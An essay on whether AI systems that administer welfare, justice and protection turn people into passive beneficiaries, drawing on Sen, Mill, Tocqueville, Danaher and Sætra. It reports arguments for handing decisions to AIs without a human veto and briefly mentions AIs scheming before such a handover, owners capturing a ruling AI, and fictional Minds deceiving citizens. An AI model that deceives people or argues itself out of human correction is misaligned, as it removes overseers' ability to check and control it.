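# Human agency and dependence when AI systems administer justice, equity and protection

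## What it means for an AI system to administer justice, equity and protection

Governments, courts and private bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets welfare, how disputes end and who needs protection from harm. Much of the criticism concerns mistakes, such as a payment stopped in error or a biased risk score. A separate question is what happens to the people served if the system makes no mistakes. Someone who gets a fair income, a just ruling and a safe home from a machine may have nothing to complain of, or may have become a passive beneficiary, who receives good outcomes without deciding how they come about, taking part in the process or being able to contest it. How bad this is, if it is bad at all, depends on what work the system does, how much of the decision it takes over and what the person has lost.

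### Three functions and four levels of delegation

Justice here means settling disputes and applying the law to particular cases. For example, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that the parties argue through documents alone.

Equity means sharing out benefits and burdens. Since 1 July 2026, an automated system in New Zealand has reviewed two benefits for people who raise other people's children, under the Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). It continues the payments if the claimant confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends them if the claimant does not reply in time.

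Protection means preventing harm. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model trained on past child welfare records, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) use the tool as their example of a system that learns its rules from data but whose logic experts can still inspect.

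The functions overlap, since a benefit review also applies a law, and a high score may bring a social worker to the door, which is a burden. It is also fair to ask whether all of this is AI. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) used the term for New Zealand's law, while the ministry said that the changes would involve no generative AI of the ChatGPT kind. Rystrøm and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether rules that people write by hand belong under the label. For the person on the receiving end, it matters more how much of the decision officials have handed over. There are four levels:

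1. The system advises, and an official decides. The Allegheny score belongs here as long as county staff choose what to do about a family.
2. The system drafts, and an official signs. With the AI arbitrator, human arbitrators revise the outcome if they see a need, confirm it and issue the award.
3. The system decides subject to appeal. New Zealand's reviews belong here, because the Ministry of Social Development's Automated Decision-Making Standard requires a route of challenge in which human reviewers can correct the result.
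4. The system decides finally. None of the three examples goes this far. It would mean a suspended benefit and nobody to appeal to.

Practice can differ from the formal arrangement these levels describe. If an arbitrator confirms every draft without reading it, the system is making the decisions. If claimants cannot use the appeal process, the decision is final for them. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* criticises the New Zealand law on this ground, arguing that knowing a machine made the decision does not help someone who lacks the support, capacity or means to challenge it.

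Advice also varies in how strongly it influences officials. Rystrøm and colleagues discuss earlier schemes that sort systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede human judgement, and object that a "suggesting" system might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. An official may find a score of 14 easier or harder to ignore than a page of fluent argument, and the level of delegation does not determine which.

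### Agency and well-being

Agency is the capacity to set one's own goals and act on them. It is distinct from well-being, since a person can be warm, fed and safe but have very little agency. A moral patient is a being that can benefit or suffer harm, whether or not it acts or decides. A newborn baby is a moral patient with almost no agency, while an adult who claims a benefit or goes to court is both a moral patient and an agent.

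Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe moral agents as those whom others expect to hold responsibility for their actions, and moral patients as those to whom society owes a duty of care. An administration could fulfil that duty perfectly and still treat adults only as moral patients.

The contrast between agency and well-being owes much to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose 1984 Dewey Lectures were published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985). Sen treated the two as perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other. Well-being concerns the quality of the person's own life, while agency concerns the goals she has chosen, which may have little to do with her own comfort. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, gives the examples of her children flourishing, the environment being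 protected and her enemies meeting their demise, and points out that success in such goals may lower a person's well-being as easily as raise it.

One of Sen's later examples shows that people can lose agency even when the outcome is the one they would have chosen. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, imagines a woman called Natasha who has decided, after some thought, to go out for the evening. Authoritarian guardians of society then order her to go out. She spends the evening as she had planned, but the guardians have forced her to do what she would have done freely. Sen calls this a violation of the process aspect of freedom. The opportunity aspect would suffer much more if they made her stay at home and polish other people's shoes. Keleher discusses a voter whom armed enthusiasts force to vote for the candidate she already preferred, and adds that the coercion will probably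 spoil some or all of her satisfaction. Agency and well-being are therefore distinct, but a loss of agency often lowers well-being as well.

Natasha's guardians use force, but a system that pays benefits or settles disputes may produce what people want without forcing anyone to do anything. On Keleher's explanation of Sen's idea of "effective freedom", this can serve people's agency even when others operate the controls, provided that they do what the person would choose and do it because she would choose it.

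Keleher illustrates this with an example in which Alex wants chocolate cake. If Bailey bakes one because Alex would choose it, Alex enjoys effective freedom without doing the baking. If Bailey bakes one only because of picking up the wrong cake mix, Alex gets the cake but no more freedom. If Bailey makes tiramisu, wrongly supposing that Alex would prefer it, Alex may still enjoy it more than the cake, which improves Alex's well-being but not Alex's agency. On Keleher's reading, Sen counts even the accidental cake as a kind of agency success, since one of Alex's goals has been met. Keleher replies that the accident doesn't reflect any power of Alex's, which seems right. If so, delivering what people want serves their agency only when the AI system does it partly because they want it.

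### Four things a person can lose

When an AI system takes over decisions in courts and welfare offices, the most obvious loss is the power to decide, and it is usually an official who loses it. The person concerned seldom had that power, since a claimant does not set her own benefit and a litigant does not write the judgment. The person does decide related matters, such as whether to claim, what to report and whether to settle. Parties to the construction cases at AAA-ICDR also decide whether to use the AI arbitrator, because the scheme is voluntary.

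People who never decide cases may still have a say in the rules, by voting or campaigning on the criteria that officials or machines apply. They can lose that say even while human officials still decide every case. In the disclosure statement for New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the ministry acknowledged that it had carried out no targeted consultation with Māori, although they are overrepresented in the welfare system.

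A person can also lose contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. This ability depends on the law, the claimant's means and how the system works. Experts can read the coefficients of a model like Allegheny's and see which facts drive a score up, but they cannot do this with a deep neural network. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that such opacity leaves citizens without the knowledge to challenge decisions effectively, and that the available explanations only approximate how the system reached its decision.

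Finally, a person can lose the ability to manage without the system. A claimant who has never had to learn the rules may be unable to make her own case when the website fails, and the local office that once helped her may have closed. Governments can get into the same position. Schmitz and Bryson warn that the provider of a product a state relies on may go bankrupt or lose interest, and that the product could be used for blackmail.

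A person who loses the ability to manage without a system becomes dependent on it, but that does not make her passive. A patient with kidney failure depends entirely on the hospital because she will die without treatment. She can still question the consultant, choose dialysis at home over dialysis on the ward, turn down a transplant, or stop treatment. Keleher describes a woman who lives in a nice house with plenty to eat and good clothes. She may not be free to choose what she wears or to invite anyone to dinner, and she may lose the house and everything in it when her husband dies. Both women depend on others, but the patient directs much of her care, while the wife has access to good things without control over them.

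Leaving work to others can add to a person's freedom. Keleher does not want to decide which van collects her letters or which airport they pass through, and she meets more of her own goals because the postal service decides for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* reports Sen's similar point that eradicating malaria from a region removes the option of living in a malarial area, yet makes the people there freer to live lives they value. Relying on an AI system for income, rulings or safety might also add to people's freedom, depending on whether the system only handles the details of carrying out their choices or has begun to make those choices for them.

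### One household and two test cases

In a hypothetical case, Dana rents a flat with her teenage son. An AI system sets her housing benefit and reviews it every year. It also decides her dispute with the landlord, who refuses to treat the mould in the bedroom and says she caused it. Because a former partner has threatened her, the system assesses the danger she is in and can call the police or move her to another address.

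Suppose this is the faulty system, which makes ordinary errors and is run by a government or company with its own interests. Dana then has plenty to object to. The system mistakes a single payment of back wages for regular income and suspends the benefit. It gives more weight to the landlord's dated photographs than to Dana's account because it learned from old cases in which landlords kept better records. It rates the former partner as low risk because he has no convictions. The ministry in charge has promised savings, so its staff are slow to look for errors that save money.

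Now suppose that the system is flawless, meaning that it is benevolent, decides better than any human official, and makes no factual errors. Dana receives the right amount on the right day. The landlord treats the mould because the system has correctly found that a leaking gutter caused it. Her former partner never gets near the flat. Dana is better off than she would have been under human officials, and it is much less clear what she could object to.

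Comparing the flawless system with the faulty one separates two kinds of objection. If Dana complains that the system misread her wages, a flawless system would remove her complaint, but it would not if she complains that nobody asked her. Objections that remain even against the flawless system concern agency itself, while the others concern error and abuse. Philosophers already argue this way. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues for leaving some decisions to humans even if a single correct answer is always available. Tasioulas suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, but that a robot judge would sacrifice something of value in criminal sentencing even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's. If that is right, Dana's three problems may need different answers.

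Objections about error still matter even though they don't apply to a flawless system, because real systems make mistakes. A family that loses its benefit by mistake has a more urgent grievance than one that got the right amount without being consulted. Some objections are only partly about error. If appeals exist only to catch mistakes, Dana has no use for one against a flawless system, but she does if she is also owed reasons for what happens to her home. Her inability to manage without the system is a worry for as long as somebody could switch it off, however good its decisions are.

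Getting every fact right does not settle questions of value either. Tasioulas holds that in many practical decisions values conflict and there is no single best way to reconcile them. In a bail decision, for example, a court may have to consider the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants, as well as the risk that the accused will abscond or reoffend. In Dana's case, the flawless system may calculate precisely how much danger she would escape by moving to another town, but that does not establish that the move is worth leaving her job and her sister. She might weigh these differently from the system without getting any fact wrong. Moving her for her own good without her consent would be paternalistic.

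We can't tell whether Dana has lost anything by asking if she is content. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, ill and overworked but satisfied with his lot because of social conditioning, and denies that such a person is doing well. Dana is neither poor nor ill under the flawless system. But people also get used to having no say, and her satisfaction might show only that she has stopped expecting one.

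## The case for letting AI systems decide

Under the flawless system, Dana has a dry bedroom, the right benefit and a former partner who stays away. Anyone who wants to keep humans in charge has to explain why she should risk losing these things. Supporters of letting AI systems decide argue that the systems would produce better outcomes, treat like cases alike, help people who cannot now afford or reach justice and aid, and give everyone more time for their own projects. Some add that people like Dana already have so little say that they would hardly notice the change.

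### Better outcomes

The argument from outcomes has three premises. Decisions about benefits, disputes and danger matter mainly because of how they affect people's lives. An AI system will make some of these decisions better than any available official. An authority that knows this but leaves those decisions to the official is choosing avoidable harm. It follows that the system should decide wherever it does better.

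The argument is strongest as a comparison between the system and the officials people actually have. Dana's caseworker may be tired, new to the job or behind on files. If the caseworker would mistake her back wages for regular income and the system would not, keeping the caseworker costs Dana her rent, and she can reasonably ask what she gets in return.

The first two premises need qualification. Tasioulas denies that only results matter in criminal sentencing, and others deny it for many other decisions. A system can also do better on average while doing worse for people whose lives are unusual, so Dana could not tell from a good overall score whether she is safer with the system or with the caseworker.

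### Like cases treated alike

Justice requires officials to treat like cases alike. Human officials often fail to, because they differ in temperament, experience and politics. A single system that applied one rule to every case would not have this problem, so in this respect it would be more just.

American asylum cases provide some of the best evidence of human inconsistency. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed decisions at all four levels of the process: 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals and 4,215 by the federal courts of appeals. Clerks assign applications to officers and judges at random, so over many cases two judges in the same building should see a similar mix of strong and weak claims. A large gap between their grant rates probably comes from the judges.

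In the Miami immigration court, Colombian asylum applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and 88% before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. The chance of winning also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

The problem has persisted. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that publishes data on the immigration courts, reported that judges' denial rates in New York ranged from 9.5% to 91.6% in 2007. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) gives a range of 1.3% to 91.6% in San Francisco over the six years to September 2024. These figures are weaker evidence than the Miami ones because they combine all nationalities and because some judges hear more cases from detained people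 or people without lawyers. Even so, gaps this large after 17 years suggest that the remedies Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors proposed, such as better training and more independent appeals, have either not happened or not been enough.

Rulings also change over time. By TRAC's count, the share of asylum seekers who won fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025. It was 5.5% in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). New judges account for part of the fall, since 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from a bench that had numbered 735. But of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Policy and caseloads changed over those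 years, so not all of this is inconsistency, but an applicant who lost in 2026 might well have won before the same judge five years earlier.

The 2026 figures also show a weakness in the argument. If every judge denied 94% of claims, the gap between judges would disappear, but applicants with good claims would be worse off than when the outcome depended on which judge they got. Consistency is worth having only if the rule is good. A single system would apply a bad rule in every court at once, and a government that wanted more denials could get them without replacing any judges.

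Supporters of AI reply that an error in a single rule is easier to find than an error spread across the habits of several hundred judges, and that correcting it once corrects it for everyone. They are right as long as outsiders can examine the rule and someone has the power and the wish to change it.

### Justice and aid for people who go without

A right is worth little to someone who cannot use it, and using one often takes skilled help, which is scarce and expensive. Once an AI system exists, handling one more case costs very little, so it could advise, represent and decide for people who now get nothing. The strongest form of this argument is that a fairly good decision this week is better than an excellent one that never comes, even if the AI is not as good as a good judge or lawyer. Dana may have put up with the mould for a year because she could not face a tribunal alone.

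Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a related case about American government agencies. Complex problems call for expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what experts do. The law therefore requires records, reasons and procedures, and these have piled up until government is slow and hard to follow. Revising one number in the national standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that AI could help agencies process masses of claims and comments, and could also help outsiders question the resulting decisions by making large records much easier to search and understand.

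This supports using AI widely more than it supports letting AI decide. An AI adviser that told Dana her rights, assembled her evidence and wrote her complaint would make it easier for her to go to a tribunal, while leaving the ruling to a human. Caputo's own proposals keep courts as overseers and would have agencies document and audit their systems. The argument for automated decisions is that if AI helps many more people bring claims, human judges and caseworkers will face longer queues, and an authority may have to choose between letting a system decide and letting people wait. How often that would happen depends on how many people have good claims that they never bring, and on whether governments would hire more staff.

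### Time for people's own projects

People spend many hours on forms, hearings and phone queues, and few value these for their own sake. If a system can do the work as well as they can, they could spend those hours on things they care about. The argument therefore rests on agency as well as comfort, as in Keleher's example of the postal service. If Dana no longer has to prove her income every year or photograph her ceiling for a hearing, she can take a course, see her sister or do nothing.

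The argument is convincing for chores, but people disagree about what counts as a chore. Dana may want to be rid of her benefit review but want to take on her landlord herself, perhaps with other tenants in the building. A system that settled the dispute overnight would save her time, but it may also take away one of the things she wanted that time for.

### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

The argument from outcomes can stretch from single cases to government as a whole. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks readers to imagine that a society discovers a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers. Should the society use it? Sætra thinks so, and asks how far the same reasoning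 applies to AI. The defence has three premises:

1. People should judge policies by the fundamental moral values of their society, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. Society should implement the policies that come out best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

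Sætra provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to find and enact policy. He calls this a technocracy, meaning rule by technical experts, as distinct from epistocracy, in which people with special knowledge of politics rule. The third premise is a supposition, because Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do the job, and he tells readers to treat the paper as void until some AI can. He points to two signs that AI might become able to. In a simulation, an "AI Economist" set taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality, and in the WeBuildAI project, the people affected helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food.

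Sætra then tests the defence against five objections. One, based on Aristotle's view of humans as political animals, is that people need to participate fully in politics to be satisfied. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, that few people take much part in politics now, and that others would prefer wealth and leisure.

Another objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that citizens would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from making policy, which may be more equality than any democracy has achieved. He adds that for Hobbes a government gains its legitimacy by keeping people secure, whoever runs it. This second answer does not address the objection, which, as Sætra words it, is a prediction about what people will accept. People may reject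 a government even if it meets Hobbes's standard.

Some people also think computers should not make decisions that affect human lives and well-being, because machines cannot be moral. Sætra says that, taken literally, this objection would rule out even the systems that help a car brake. Power also cannot corrupt a machine's morals if it has none. He thinks the real worry is who is accountable for the decision.

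Sætra answers the objection that AI is too opaque for people to control by arguing that politicians already rely on economists whose reasoning they cannot follow, and judge the advice by its results. The philosopher John Danaher had rejected this kind of answer, arguing that a fault in today's government doesn't justify a worse version of the same fault. Sætra says he claims only that an AI technocracy could improve on the current system. But he admits that people know roughly how human leaders fail, whereas an AI might fail in ways people could neither detect nor correct.

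The last objection concerns accountability. Politicians answer for their officials because they are supposed to control them, but they would not control an AI technocrat in the same way. Sætra suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise the system.

Sætra concludes that the defence survives if humans still decide democratically what their fundamental values are and what a good society would look like, and if they can supervise the system, step in and scale it back. Models trained on normal behaviour went wrong during the Covid-19 pandemic. Unlike the magical box, such systems also come from companies that mostly want profit. Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In an interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he advised against going "all out" for technocracy and criticised the wish to optimise politics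 away.

The weak point in this argument is the line between goals, which people set, and policies, which the AI makes. Suppose citizens vote to reduce hardship and reward work. Somebody must still decide how fast a worker's benefit falls as her wages rise. A slow reduction gives her more reason to work extra hours but leaves less money for people with no wages. The vote doesn't settle how to balance the two, so an AI that sets the rate is choosing between values. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, which makes it hard to see where human control of "fundamental" values would end.

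Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the AI should have the power, because officials could ask it for the best policy and enact it themselves. Sætra needs a further premise, that people would too often ignore or spoil its advice.

### Handing decisions to a superintelligence

In 2026, some writers went further than Sætra. They imagined a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and asked what democracy would then be for. One argument from online debates is that people bind governments with fixed rules because they distrust officials, who might abuse their discretion or favour their friends. But any fixed rule gives a bad result in some cases, where everyone would prefer an exception. A benevolent superintelligence could make those exceptions safely, and could keep life predictable by telling anyone who asked whether a plan would get them into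 trouble. On this view, some rights would also lose their purpose. Many people who see no value in hate speech want the law to protect it because they don't trust a government to draw the line, but they could trust the superintelligence to do so.

This argument works for those parts of democracy that exist only to guard against bad rulers. It also assumes that the superintelligence cannot fall under the control of a person or group with other aims, who could then defeat any opposition. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend democracy and markets even for a far future with transformative AI, partly because democracy corrects errors. Voters don't need to know which policy is best to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, since people will know less about what lies ahead and bad policies could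 last longer.

Correcting errors would matter less with the flawless system, but another of Goldstein and Salib's reasons still applies to it. People hold different moral values, and elections, debate and rights help them reach compromises. A superintelligence might suggest excellent terms, but the parties would still have to decide whether to accept them. Goldstein and Salib also judge institutions mainly by how well they promote social welfare, which is the same standard used in the argument from outcomes. They would therefore have fewer objections to an AI that reliably did better than voters.

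In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs. His reasons are that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim at virtue and evolution did not, that they could be far more intelligent, and that they could decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Adelstein adds that these AIs should be willing to revise their values after reflection, since every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably makes some too.

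Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before the handover that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should be good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences and be unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also have handled smaller decisions well, such as those involved in running a company. An early handover should ideally be reversible.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against letting the AI advise while humans keep a veto, comparing this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. When the two disagree, Carlsen is nearly always right, so the veto makes the play worse. People would also be most likely to reject the advice they most needed, because they have already corrected the errors they didn't mind correcting. This argument fills the gap in Sætra's defence. But the comparison works because the beginner and Carlsen both want to win and the rules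 determine who has won. If Dana refuses to leave town, her goal may differ from the system's goal for her.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that democracies already hand power to representatives and deny children the vote, and that participation may be valuable only for its results. Another argument in the reply is that a human monopoly on power would exclude digital minds, conscious AIs that may one day vastly outnumber humans. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. These arguments do little to show who should review Dana's benefit, but the points about virtue, intelligence and the veto apply to her directly.

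Readers raised several problems in the comments on the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Bentham's Bulldog had been a visiting scholar. One reader warned of capture, arguing that states and companies can rewrite an AI in a way that they cannot rewrite a person, so whoever controlled a ruling AI would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI under such control would not be virtuous and so would not qualify. The reader replied that its owners could make it virtuous to secure the handover and seize control afterwards. This is a difficulty for any test carried out before the handover.

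An AI's philosophical work would also be hard to check, because philosophers disagree about the right answers. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that AIs could evaluate one another's philosophy well enough to solve this problem. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein gave perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly, and argued that even if they fell short, they would probably come closer than humans. The proposed handover therefore depends on conditions that people may be unable to confirm have been met.

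### How much would people lose?

Perhaps people would give up very little. In a large country, one vote almost never decides an election. A reader in the same Forethought discussion argued that each person's influence over the government approaches zero, so democracy is valuable mainly for how well it governs. Sætra asks what would change if AI made the decisions instead of bureaucrats. Dana already sends in a form and waits, and under an AI system she would do the same but get an answer sooner.

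Another reader distinguished agency in one's own life from humanity's control over the biggest political questions. Most people have almost no control over those questions, yet many run their own lives, and they might have more freedom under a benevolent AI ruler than they have today. If so, someone could gain agency in her own life even though she lost her vote.

The argument about voting is incomplete, though, because voters together can remove a government even if each vote counts for almost nothing. If everyone lost the vote, each person would lose little influence, but the public would lose that collective power. The error correction that Goldstein and Salib describe depends on it.

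Claimants can also influence the outcome of their cases. An asylum seeker can find a lawyer, bring a witness or explain a gap in her story. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors found that legal representation strongly affected an asylum seeker's chance of winning. Lawyers may pick stronger cases, which would explain some of the difference, but arguing a case well probably helps too. Whether claimants would keep these opportunities depends on how the AI system takes evidence. If they lost them, the claim that nothing would change would be much weaker.

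### Two imagined societies

Descriptions of a good future with AI differ in how much they leave for people to decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes one such future in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) summarises it as a future in which powerful AI packs a century of scientific progress into about a decade and perhaps secures the lead of Western democracies for the long term. Most of the essay concerns disease, poverty and peace, but Amodei also suggests that AI could make legal decisions more impartial, without literally replacing judges, and help people get the services the law promises them.

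People in this future still vote, sit as judges and choose how to spend their days. Amodei argues that an activity doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. The essay is much less definite about how people would get an income once their labour had lost its value. Possibilities include a large universal basic income and an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, based ultimately on human values. Dana's income would then depend on what the systems thought of her, whereas a basic income would let her spend her money and time as she liked without having to please anyone.

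The Culture, the society in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, leaves far more to machines. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. People can have almost anything they ask for, so there is no money. They choose where to live, what to do, what sex to be and when to die, and they work only as a hobby. There is hardly any law. If someone commits murder, a machine follows the killer to make sure they don't do it again.

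The citizens of the Culture also have a say in politics. In the essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks describes referendums that anyone can propose and in which the humans and machines affected can vote. In the novels, the Culture votes to go to war, and a faction that objects breaks away. But the Minds do nearly all the planning, and they don't always consult the citizens. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's agents manipulate a champion game-player into a mission that serves their plans.

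The Culture, Banks's fictional society run by machines called Minds, is a useful test of the claim that letting machines run things would make people passive. Its citizens have an enormous range of choice in their private lives and real votes on some public questions. But they could not run their world without the Minds, and when the Minds deceive them they may never find out. The Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way, so his fiction cannot show that such a society would work.

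### Who says what is better?

All four arguments assume that "better" can be measured independently of the choices of the people affected. The argument from outcomes requires a way to rank results. The argument from consistency requires a way to tell which cases are alike, but two asylum seekers may match in nationality and evidence and still differ in something that one of them thinks decisive. The access argument counts a ruling or a payment as help whether or not the recipient would have accepted something else. The argument from free time assumes that people value the hours they gain more than the tasks they give up.

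Sætra needs only a weaker form of the assumption, that once people have chosen the basic values together, the AI can rank policies without consulting them again. Bentham's Bulldog would have AIs pursue what is objectively good, if anything is, and otherwise a compromise between the moral views that people would reach after ideal reflection. In the second case, people's values matter a great deal, but the AI works out what people would conclude instead of waiting for them to conclude it.

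Much of what Dana needs fits the assumption well. A dry bedroom is better for her son than a damp one whatever she chooses, and a moisture meter can confirm that it is dry. A violent man at the door is bad for her on any view. The argument from outcomes is most persuasive in cases like these.

Other cases are harder. Goldstein and Salib, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, point out that people cannot put into words much of what they know about their own wants, but they reveal it when they choose between real options at real prices. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, this information doesn't exist until the moment of choice, when the person and the options produce it together. A reader who replied to Bentham's Bulldog made a similar complaint from experience. People kept explaining to him why he had voted for Brexit and were always wrong, he said, and he did not see how even a superintelligence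 could work out his values from that one vote.

On the weaker version of Hayek's view, the AI has a practical problem that better data and a good record of past choices might partly solve. The stronger version limits even a flawless system. Such a system could know the rents in both towns, the risk from the former partner and how often Dana sees her sister. But if Dana has not yet decided what she would give up to be safe, there may be no fact about her preference for the system to get right.

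## Passive beneficiaries: whether a good life needs one's own decisions

Suppose Dana does have a settled preference and the flawless system acts on it. She would have stayed in town, near her job and her sister, so the system keeps her there and makes the flat safe. In Sen's terms her agency may have suffered little, because the system did what she would have chosen and did it for that reason. But she made no decision herself, and several writers think a life full of such episodes would be worse for that, however well it went. Some think this is because deciding forms people's character, others because it makes them happier or is valuable in itself. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

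### Mill's good despot

The philosopher John Stuart Mill considered the same question about a king. People had long said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill (1861) called this a radical and pernicious mistake. He granted for the sake of argument that the despot would make good laws, appoint the best people and run the courts as well as the state of the country allowed. He thought this an enormous concession, since the monarch would have to be all-seeing and would have only 24 hours in a day. The flawless system is not limited in what it can see or how much it can do in a day, so it fits Mill's description better than any king could.

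Mill wrote that despotism would result in "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He argued that few people will think hard about a subject if their conclusions can have no effect. Under the despot, families would still run their own households, a few scholars would study for pleasure, and officials would learn their trade. Everyone else would understand public affairs about as well as someone who has never picked up a tool understands carpentry. Their sympathies would shrink too, because in Mill's view people come to care about something by acting for it.

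Later in the chapter, Mill says that a shopkeeper who serves on a jury or holds a parish office has to weigh interests other than his own and apply a rule other than his own advantage. Without such duties, Mill thought, neighbours never work together on anything and so become only rivals.

Mill's claim is mainly about character, not about whether passive people feel unhappy, although he distrusted their contentment. He thought most of it was really discontent combined with laziness, and that it tended to turn into envy. He called the active character "intrinsically the best", which is a claim about worth, but nearly all of his argument concerns the effects of being active or passive. Mill would have much less to object to if people could live under a benevolent ruler without suffering the effects of passivity.

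Mill's evidence for the effects is poor. It consists largely of examples from Greece and Rome and prejudiced generalisations about the envy of "Orientals" and southern Europeans. His psychology is also doubtful, since plenty of people study chess or local history for no practical purpose. A narrower claim is easier to believe. Dana will probably learn less about housing law if she never has a use for it, and she may take less interest in her neighbours' damp if none of them needs her help. Mill was also describing a ruler who managed all of a nation's common business, whereas a system that only reviews benefits has a much smaller role.

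Mill considered a despot who held his power in reserve and allowed a free press, local self-government and elected councils. These freedoms would undo much of the harm of despotism, but sooner or later public opinion would go against him. He would then have to either give way, which would make him a constitutional king in all but name, or suppress the opinion he had allowed to form. The same choice would arise under the flawless system the first time Dana and her neighbours voted for something it rated as unwise.

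### Tocqueville's mild power

Two decades before Mill, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a gentler version of the same thing. In *Democracy in America* (1840), he expected modern democracies to produce guardians more often than tyrants. He imagined an immense power that provides for people's security, foresees their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns, until all it has left to do is relieve them of thinking and of "the trouble of living". It would resemble a parent, except that it would keep people in childhood for good instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but it would constantly hinder people from acting for themselves.

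Tocqueville accepts that such a power works for people's happiness and that they may well enjoy it. He objects that it lowers their worth, because they gradually lose the ability to think, feel and act for themselves and, he says, sink below the level of humanity. His judgment is harsher than Mill's, and it doesn't depend on anyone being discontented.

Tocqueville was inclined to think freedom in small matters more important than freedom in great ones, if people could not have both. A government makes great demands rarely and of few people, but small interferences affect everyone every day and wear down the will without provoking resistance. Sætra would do the reverse, letting citizens choose their fundamental values and giving most other decisions to AI. Tocqueville knew of a similar compromise, in which people elect their guardians and then return to depending on them. He much preferred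 this to unelected guardians, but he doubted that people who had given up running their own affairs would choose their rulers well.

Dana's three problems are small matters in Tocqueville's sense, but they differ in how much they involved her own will. Officials already impose the benefit review on her, so a machine that takes it over replaces a clerk. She could, however, have argued with her landlord, organised the other tenants or gone to a tribunal, and the system settles the dispute before she does any of these. Tocqueville's worry applies much more to systems that act before people can than to systems that take over work officials already do.

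### Danaher's argument about moral patients

The philosopher John Danaher (2019) raises a similar worry about robots and AI in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*. He counts people as moral patients to the extent that they receive benefits and harms without taking charge of the moral side of their own lives. He thinks of agency as something like a muscle, which people may stop using once they have little need of it, though he doesn't claim that machines will strip anyone of the status of a moral agent. One of his illustrations is the film *WALL-E*, in which the last humans sit idle in motorised chairs on a spaceship while robots that seem to care about them carry them around, feed them and entertain them.

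The argument runs as follows:

1. Anything that threatens to suppress people's moral agency, so that they live more as moral patients, threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. There is good reason to think that trends in robotics and AI will suppress moral agency in this way.
3. So there is good reason to think that these trends threaten foundational values.

Danaher draws on Western moral and political thought to support the first premise. Virtue ethics, which goes back to ancient Greece, holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty. Liberal states limit coercion because they regard citizens as capable of running their own lives. Moral progress has often meant recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, especially slaves and women.

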